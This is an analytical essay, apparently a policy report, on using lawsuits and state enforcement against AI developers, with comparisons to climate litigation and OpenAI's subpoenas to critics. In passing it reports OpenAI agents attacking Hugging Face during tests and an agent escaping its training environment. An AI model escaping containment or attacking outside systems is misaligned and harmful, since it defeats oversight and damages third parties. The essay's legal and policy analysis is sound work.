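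Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. In June, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, said they told OpenAI to stop the tests that had caused the attack until it could show it could run them responsibly. Alabama then issued its own subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A nonprofit could have written the same letter, but it can't issue a subpoena, and it normally has to survive a demurrer before it can make much use of discovery.

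State penalties can also be large. Tom's Hardware reports that in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, penalized at $5,000 each, or $375 million in total, and that the state later won another $567 million to abate a public nuisance. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the same number of violations could cost OpenAI up to $750 million. That is less than 0.1% of the company's value, which Florida says investors put at $850 billion.

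### How the orders compare

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Limit on new models | Exception | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Five developers | Nothing more capable than each company's best in November 2026; no AI-directed research toward stronger AI | None | None |
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | No new models | Independent safeguards and approval | Penalties and damages |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models | OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Penalties, damages and profits |

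Florida's order covers even new models weaker than existing ones, but OpenAI could satisfy it by getting an outside reviewer's approval. It is probably the easiest of the three to administer, although somebody would have to choose the reviewer and the standard. Under the eight states' exception, a judge who took the word "ensure" literally would ban self-improving models altogether, because nobody can yet guarantee that a highly capable model will share human values.

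The states are also more likely than the nonprofits to bargain away the limit on development. An attorney general who won strong protections for children could call that a victory and drop the rest. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that only Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety. That suggests Florida will hold out longer than most states, but it also shows that other states settle readily.

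### Families and defective products

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued that October in federal court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations.

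Both families rely on product liability. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The families don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a family shows that the design contributed to the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This helps anyone suing an AI developer, because the developer has nearly all the evidence about how its model works. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger.

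The families first have to show that a chatbot is a product, and courts have usually held that information isn't one. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers who relied on it became critically ill. But in May 2025, in *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google, which had allegedly contributed to the technology. The maker of an underlying model might therefore be liable for a defective app that another company sells.

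Conway decided only that *Garcia* could continue. The parties told her in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide in that case whether Character.AI was defective. In *Raine*, OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

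Tech Justice Law represented both families alongside private law firms. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, contributed technical and policy expertise. A small nonprofit can afford this role because a private firm can take its fee from any award. But Garcia's settlement meant that no appeals court would review Conway's ruling on products.

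The lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are a closer model for a catastrophe, because most of the victims were not ChatGPT users seeking its advice. Police say the accused gunman got advice from ChatGPT on weapons, ammunition and where to find the most people. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the families amended their complaints, OpenAI again asked the federal court to dismiss them in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

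A developer could make the same arguments if someone used its model to create a pathogen. If the court accepts them, victims would have a much harder case. If it rejects them, developers would have a financial reason to prevent misuse well before anyone attempted an attack on that scale.

### Can damages deter a disaster nobody survives?

Liability normally makes a company careful because the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. This incentive stops working when the harm exceeds the company's assets or leaves nobody to collect damages. A company that thinks only about money then has little reason to spend more on preventing an enormous disaster than on preventing one just large enough to bankrupt it.

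In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harm too large for anyone to compensate. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have become such a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Punitive damages usually punish malice or recklessness, but Weil's proposal would require neither.

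Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a flaw that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company could pay only a hundredth of the damage, so its own expected cost is $1 million. The same flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that would cost its victims $20 million, which adds $2 million in expected damages. The company therefore expects to pay $3 million and would refuse to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed both dangers, even though the safeguard would prevent $102 million in expected harm.

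The missing $99 million is the expected harm from the disaster that the company would never pay for. The smaller accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so if it happened, the court would have to add $990 million in punitive damages to make up the difference. The company's expected liability would then be $102 million, and it would buy the safeguard.

Weil would award more in punitive damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The case for them would be strong if an agent escaped during a test and damaged someone's computers, but not if a chatbot gave bad diet advice. Even if the Raines have an excellent claim for ordinary damages, they might get little extra under Weil's rule, because preventing the kind of harm they allege might do little to prevent an engineered pandemic.

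The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of accident Weil had in mind, but his proposal requires an injured party to sue, and Hugging Face indicated that it would not. It might have sued if it had stood to win $990 million.

Existing law wouldn't allow an award like that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the one in the example is about 50 times. Florida normally limits punitive damages to the greater of $500,000 or three times the ordinary damages, which would allow only $60 million. Weil's most helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive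 damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, which would include almost everyone an AI catastrophe would threaten. State legislatures could change their own caps but not the constitutional limits.

### Liability without fault

Weil also wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting rock. Someone who uses explosives must pay for the damage they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which summarises injury law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

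Very few companies train frontier models, so training them isn't a common activity, though a developer might argue that AI is in common use because more than a billion people use it. Blasting is similar, since many people live in buildings whose foundations required it but few handle dynamite. The other condition depends on whether reasonable care would make the activity safe. If even the best available methods can't reliably control a model, as some of the companies' own leaders have suggested, the risk remains when everyone is careful.

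Strict liability would help victims in cases where negligence law doesn't. To prove negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and there may not have been one. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay anyway, which gives it a reason to look for better precautions or delay the model. Strict liability could also cover models that a company never released or sold, like those that attacked Hugging Face, whereas product liability would fit them poorly.

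Judge Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) weakens Weil's argument for strict liability. A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and Posner refused to hold its manufacturer strictly liable because somebody's carelessness had probably caused the leak and ordinary care could have prevented it. OpenAI could make the same argument about the attack on Hugging Face if better containment would have kept its agents inside the test. But that argument would suggest that somebody had been negligent, and OpenAI might then have to pay damages for negligence. No court seems to have classified frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous.

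### Would any of this work in time?

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove fault but still has to prove which company's AI caused the harm. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never learn whether the attacker used a model, let alone whose. California courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her a tumour, but she couldn't identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court let her sue several makers and divided liability by market share. That was reasonable because they had all made the drug from the same formula. AI models and their safeguards differ, so the same rule could make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a reckless developer's model.

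Weil's proposal reduces the insolvency problem but does not solve it. It works only if warning accidents are much more common than disasters. If the smaller accident in the example had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $99 billion, almost everything the company owned. If no warning accident came before the disaster, there would be no award. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their safety practices. But California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, which matter most here, so the legislature would have to change that rule first.

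Courts are also slow, although this matters less for damages than for an injunction. A company can become more careful years before it has to pay damages, but only if it is fairly confident that a court would make it pay. *Garcia* lasted about 15 months and ended without a ruling on whether the product was defective. If a developer expects to build AGI by 2030, an uncertain judgment that might become final in 2033 probably won't affect its decisions much.

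## Does litigation change what companies do, and what does it cost?

Lawsuits and the threat of them have influenced how OpenAI is governed and probably how chatbots treat teenagers, but no court has yet stopped a company from developing a frontier model. Research on climate lawsuits, which have a longer record, suggests that plaintiffs can win in court and still change very little. Suing is also slow and expensive, and several of OpenAI's critics have needed lawyers even though they hadn't sued anyone.

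### What has changed at AI companies

Binding orders are the rarest result. Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, and the Florida judge does not seem to have ruled on limits to new models. The Tom's Guide article *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the November suit changes nothing for people who use chatbots today.

Negotiation has achieved more than litigation. In October 2025, the two attorneys general won changes to OpenAI's governance without suing. Outsiders learn much less from settlements of private lawsuits. Megan Garcia's settlement with Character.AI, for example, is confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the company promised to change anything.

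Two AI companies changed their products within about a year of families suing them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks after the Raines filed their case in August 2025. That October, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Both changes were much cheaper than delaying a frontier model would be.

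The biggest changes companies made in 2026 had stated causes other than litigation. OpenAI paused training its most capable models on 25 September, after an agent got out of its training environment. LASST sued four days later and the four nonprofits sued in November, so neither suit explains the pause. Earlier legal pressure may have contributed, since fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI in August to stop the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, and Florida was already suing the company.

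On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The only evidence connecting the delay to the nonprofits' lawsuit is that they had sued Anthropic 18 days earlier. However, a company has good reason not to credit a lawsuit, since doing so would encourage more.

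### Documents that outlast the case

Musk lost at trial, but his lawsuit forced the disclosure of a good deal of information. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's brief dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). That October the same judge ordered Ilya Sutskever to produce a "self-deleting" document known as the Brockman memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

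Other plaintiffs then benefited from Musk's case. Greg Brockman's journal came to light there, and in March 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give it to the media companies and others suing over copyright, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that two months later the judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony by Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. EyesOnOpenAI also used evidence from Musk's case to write its petition about the Cerebras contract.

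A safety group might therefore gain from a case it could never have afforded. But this evidence mostly concerns money and promises. No nonprofit seems to have used discovery to get a developer's internal risk assessments, and no document from Musk's case is known to have changed how OpenAI tests its models.

### Attention, investors and legislatures

It is hard to show that lawsuits have made the public more worried about AI. AI mattered to many voters in November, but they voted nine days before the four nonprofits sued. Tom's Guide describes the suit as part of a wider backlash. It also mentions the arrest of five protesters who opposed Anthropic's share listing mainly because they feared a financial crash.

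Investors have not visibly punished the defendants. Anthropic went public the week after the nonprofits sued it. Insurers could put pressure on developers by refusing to cover them, but in the clearest reported example of insurers reacting to an AI lawsuit, they refused to cover the founder of a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that every insurer he approached refused to sell him legal insurance after OpenAI subpoenaed his organization, the Midas Project.

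The evidence that lawsuits influence legislatures is slightly better. Megan Garcia campaigned for a law on companion chatbots that California passed in 2025, and her son's case gave legislators a specific harm to prevent. But no law on catastrophic AI risk seems to have resulted from a lawsuit, and Encode's main legislative success, SB 53, followed a vetoed bill.

### What Urgenda achieved

The Dutch climate case *Urgenda* is unusual because a researcher has tried to measure what it achieved. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut national greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. Urgenda, the environmental group that sued, had originally asked for 40%.

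The government appears to have met the target. Reported emissions fell from 220.5 million tonnes to 164.3 million, a cut of 25.5%. But Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, calculated that the measures the government took because of the ruling accounted for only about 1.3 million tonnes of the cut.

Some of the measures also moved emissions abroad. A Dutch tax on foreign waste, for example, diverted some rubbish from Dutch incinerators to British landfills. Mayer estimates that the measures would slightly increase global emissions over the decade, by about 0.3 million tonnes.

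On these figures, the Netherlands would have cut its emissions by about 24.9% without the measures. The ruling may have helped the government reach the 25% target the court ordered, although the uncertainty in the emissions data is larger than that difference. The government could comply with the order while doing almost nothing for the climate.

Mayer is less convincing when he suggests that the ruling may have damaged support for climate policy as much as it raised awareness, because nobody can measure either effect well. Dutch judges still issue such orders. Early in 2026 Greenpeace won a ruling that gave the government 18 months to set binding emissions targets for the whole economy. On 24 November an appeal court refused to suspend the order, except for aviation and shipping, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026).

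### Shell and the argument that others will do it

*Milieudefensie v. Shell* is closer to the AI cases because the defendant is a company. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued in 2018. In 2021 a court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030, including emissions from customers burning its fuel.

An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single company should cut them. TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* reports that the court also thought an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers, and other companies would take over the trade. According to the law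 firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the court refused an order on Shell's own emissions because Shell was already doing what Milieudefensie had asked.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026 but has not ruled. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal court had used a broad standard to find a duty and then a much narrower one to decide what the duty required (Milieudefensie, 2026). A decision is expected in early 2027, according to Insurance Journal (2026), or in the second or third quarter, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). The case will be about nine years old by then, and it may continue after that.

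Shell doesn't seem to have changed course. Milieudefensie, its opponent in the case, says the company has expanded its fossil fuel business since the 2024 ruling and bought a Canadian shale producer for about $14 billion, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. If Milieudefensie is right, a legal duty that sets no specific figure has not restrained Shell much.

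However, a French court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). According to Milieudefensie's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*, the judges rejected TotalEnergies' argument that an obligation would be ineffective because someone else would sell the fuel.

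### Share prices and success rates

Sato, Gostlow and Higham (2024), in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, studied how investors react to climate lawsuits, using filings and decisions from 108 cases against companies listed in the United States and Europe. For each filing or decision, they compared the company's actual share return with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise, a method called an event study.

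Returns were 0.41% lower on average after a filing or a decision against the company. For the largest fossil fuel producers, they were 0.57% lower after a filing and 1.50% lower after a decision against them. Lawsuits with a new legal argument, or in a new jurisdiction, had larger effects.

A 0.57% fall would take $5.7 billion off a company worth $1 trillion, which is far more than it would spend on lawyers. But shares in large technology companies often move by more than 0.57% in a day, so nobody could confidently detect the effect of a single AI lawsuit. An earlier version of the paper (Sato, Gostlow and Higham, 2023) found no significant effect when plaintiffs sued companies other than the largest fossil fuel producers. Nor was there a significant effect before 2019, according to *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, a summary by the law firm Anderson Strathern. Investors may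 likewise ignore lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk until somebody wins one. A lower share price also wouldn't prove that the company had changed its behaviour.

Joana Setzer and Catherine Higham, who track climate cases at the London School of Economics, have classified a little over half of the decided cases outside the United States as favourable to climate action. Claimants did better in cases about misleading climate claims, winning about 70% of those that had concluded by Setzer and Higham's 2024 review. In those cases, judges decide whether a company told the truth, as they routinely do in other cases. Claimants also choose which cases to bring, so these rates don't predict the outcome of an unusually ambitious one.

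### Where the comparison breaks down

Plaintiffs in AI cases have a harder task than climate plaintiffs. Emissions can be counted in tonnes, and scientists broadly agree on how they warm the planet, yet the Dutch appeal court still couldn't decide on a figure for Shell's emissions cuts. AI capability has no agreed unit. Dutch judges could also draw on the Paris Agreement and human rights treaties, and Dutch law lets an organisation sue in the public interest without having lost money. The American nonprofits have no comparable treaty on AI, and they must prove their own losses.

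Delay also matters more in AI cases. Urgenda's first victory came five and a half years before the deadline for cutting emissions, so the government still had to comply after appealing twice. If a case against an AI developer took that long, the company might have released many new models before the final ruling.

### Money, time and precedent

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023. In July 2026 it and 16 other media organisations were still accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A nonprofit with three employees can't pay lawyers for that long, as a large newspaper can. A lawsuit that seeks only an injunction also produces no damages to pay them with. California judges can order a defendant to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but only after the plaintiff wins a case that enforces an important public right.

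Losing a lawsuit can hurt other plaintiffs' cases. Three Colorado local governments began the Boulder climate case in 2018 (Donovan 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*), and the US Supreme Court could now use it to end similar lawsuits across the country. The risk is smaller at first in San Francisco, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. But if the four nonprofits appealed and lost, a published opinion that nuisance law doesn't cover AI development would bind every trial judge in California, including the one hearing the state's case against OpenAI. The nonprofits could limit the damage by accepting the loss instead of appealing.

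Suing also exposes a plaintiff to discovery. The four nonprofits say they lost staff time, so the companies can demand records of what the nonprofits' staff were doing and why. Those records might include conversations with whistleblowers or legislators.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), including Encode, LASST, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also sent personal subpoenas to Calvin, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Max Tegmark of the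 Future of Life Institute.

*OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the nine demands OpenAI made of Encode. Six concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader, and sought the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance, and all of its documents about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. OpenAI also reportedly asked LASST for everything LASST had on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have prevented OpenAI's restructuring.

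Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had raised "legitimate questions" by supporting Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said the process server had phoned Calvin in advance.

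The recipients called it intimidation. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to go after supporters of SB 53. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk, and pointed out that the Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, noted that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He also said LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not filed briefs in Musk's case.

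OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. It had accused him of harassing the company, and in August Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he must face those claims, according to Malay Mail (2025). But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's private messages about a safety bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see the relevance even of asking whether Musk had funded the nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Kwon defended the requests after seeing the criticism, which weakens the most charitable explanation, that OpenAI's lawyers asked for everything out of habit and nobody stopped them.

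No judge seems to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply with OpenAI's subpoenas. Encode objected in writing and says it never got a reply. Under the federal rules, if OpenAI still wanted the documents, it then had to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

The court did limit OpenAI's discovery in a related dispute. A judge had allowed questions about Musk's bid for OpenAI, but later said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was pursuing. On 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid and Meta's possible role had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

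Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project risked losing sources as well as money. Its report *The OpenAI Files* relied partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and future sources may not talk if they think a subpoena could reveal their names.

### Do anti-SLAPP laws help?

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is meant to punish or silence speech. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, if a defendant shows that a claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, the judge strikes the claim unless the plaintiff produces enough evidence to show that it could win.

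The law has protected critics of a technology company before. X, Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech on the platform. In 2024 Judge Charles Breyer struck X's state-law claims under the anti-SLAPP law and dismissed the case, which he wrote was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". But protection depends on where the company sues. X sued another critic, Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, where the regional appeals court has held that the state's anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply in federal cases.

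Anti-SLAPP laws would help a nonprofit if an AI company sued it for defamation. They were little use against OpenAI's subpoenas because OpenAI was not suing the recipients, so there was no claim to strike. The recipients had to rely on the ordinary rule against unduly burdensome subpoenas and on the First Amendment, which gives some protection to a group's membership, donors and internal discussions. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit protected a political campaign's private strategy messages under the First Amendment, but it limited the protection to internal messages, so Encode's emails to legislators might not have qualified. A law that made companies pay for overbroad subpoenas to their critics would have helped more than anti-SLAPP laws did.

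### A freeze or something smaller?

Groups that agree AI could be catastrophic can still disagree about what to ask a judge for. Supporters of broad lawsuits can argue that if more capable models could kill everyone, better containment during tests is not enough, and only a halt would be. An extreme demand might also make a judge more comfortable with a moderate order, and it attracts far more attention.

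The argument for narrow lawsuits is that they are easier to win and that each victory helps the next plaintiff. A judge can decide whether an AI agent broke into a computer without deciding the future of AI. But a company could contain its agents perfectly and still build a more dangerous model, much as the Dutch government met its target with measures that did little for the climate.

Tyler Whitmer is pursuing both strategies. He is one of the lawyers seeking the freeze, and his organisation, LASST, is suing OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. LASST had also filed an amicus brief in one of the first lawsuits about AI agents, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Pursuing both makes sense as long as the freeze case doesn't set a bad precedent before the narrower ones are decided. For a small group that can afford only one lawsuit, a narrow one looks like the better choice, because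 even a partial win would probably change how companies run their tests.

Critics of both strategies say that lawsuits slow careful companies while others carry on. This is a serious objection to suing OpenAI alone, and OpenAI has made it. The four nonprofits partly avoid it by suing five developers at once. Frontier models are also harder to replace than oil, because few companies can train a model as capable as the leading developers' models, whereas another trader could quickly take over Shell's sales. A freeze would still not cover Chinese developers, and its value would depend on how quickly they caught up.

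Lawsuits may also penalise openness. The nonprofits' best evidence includes OpenAI's account of its agents' attack, Amodei's estimate of the danger and the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. A company that had said nothing would have been harder to sue, and other companies may decide to say less. Laws that require every large developer to report serious incidents, as SB 53 does, reduce that problem because companies can't legally hide those incidents to avoid being sued.
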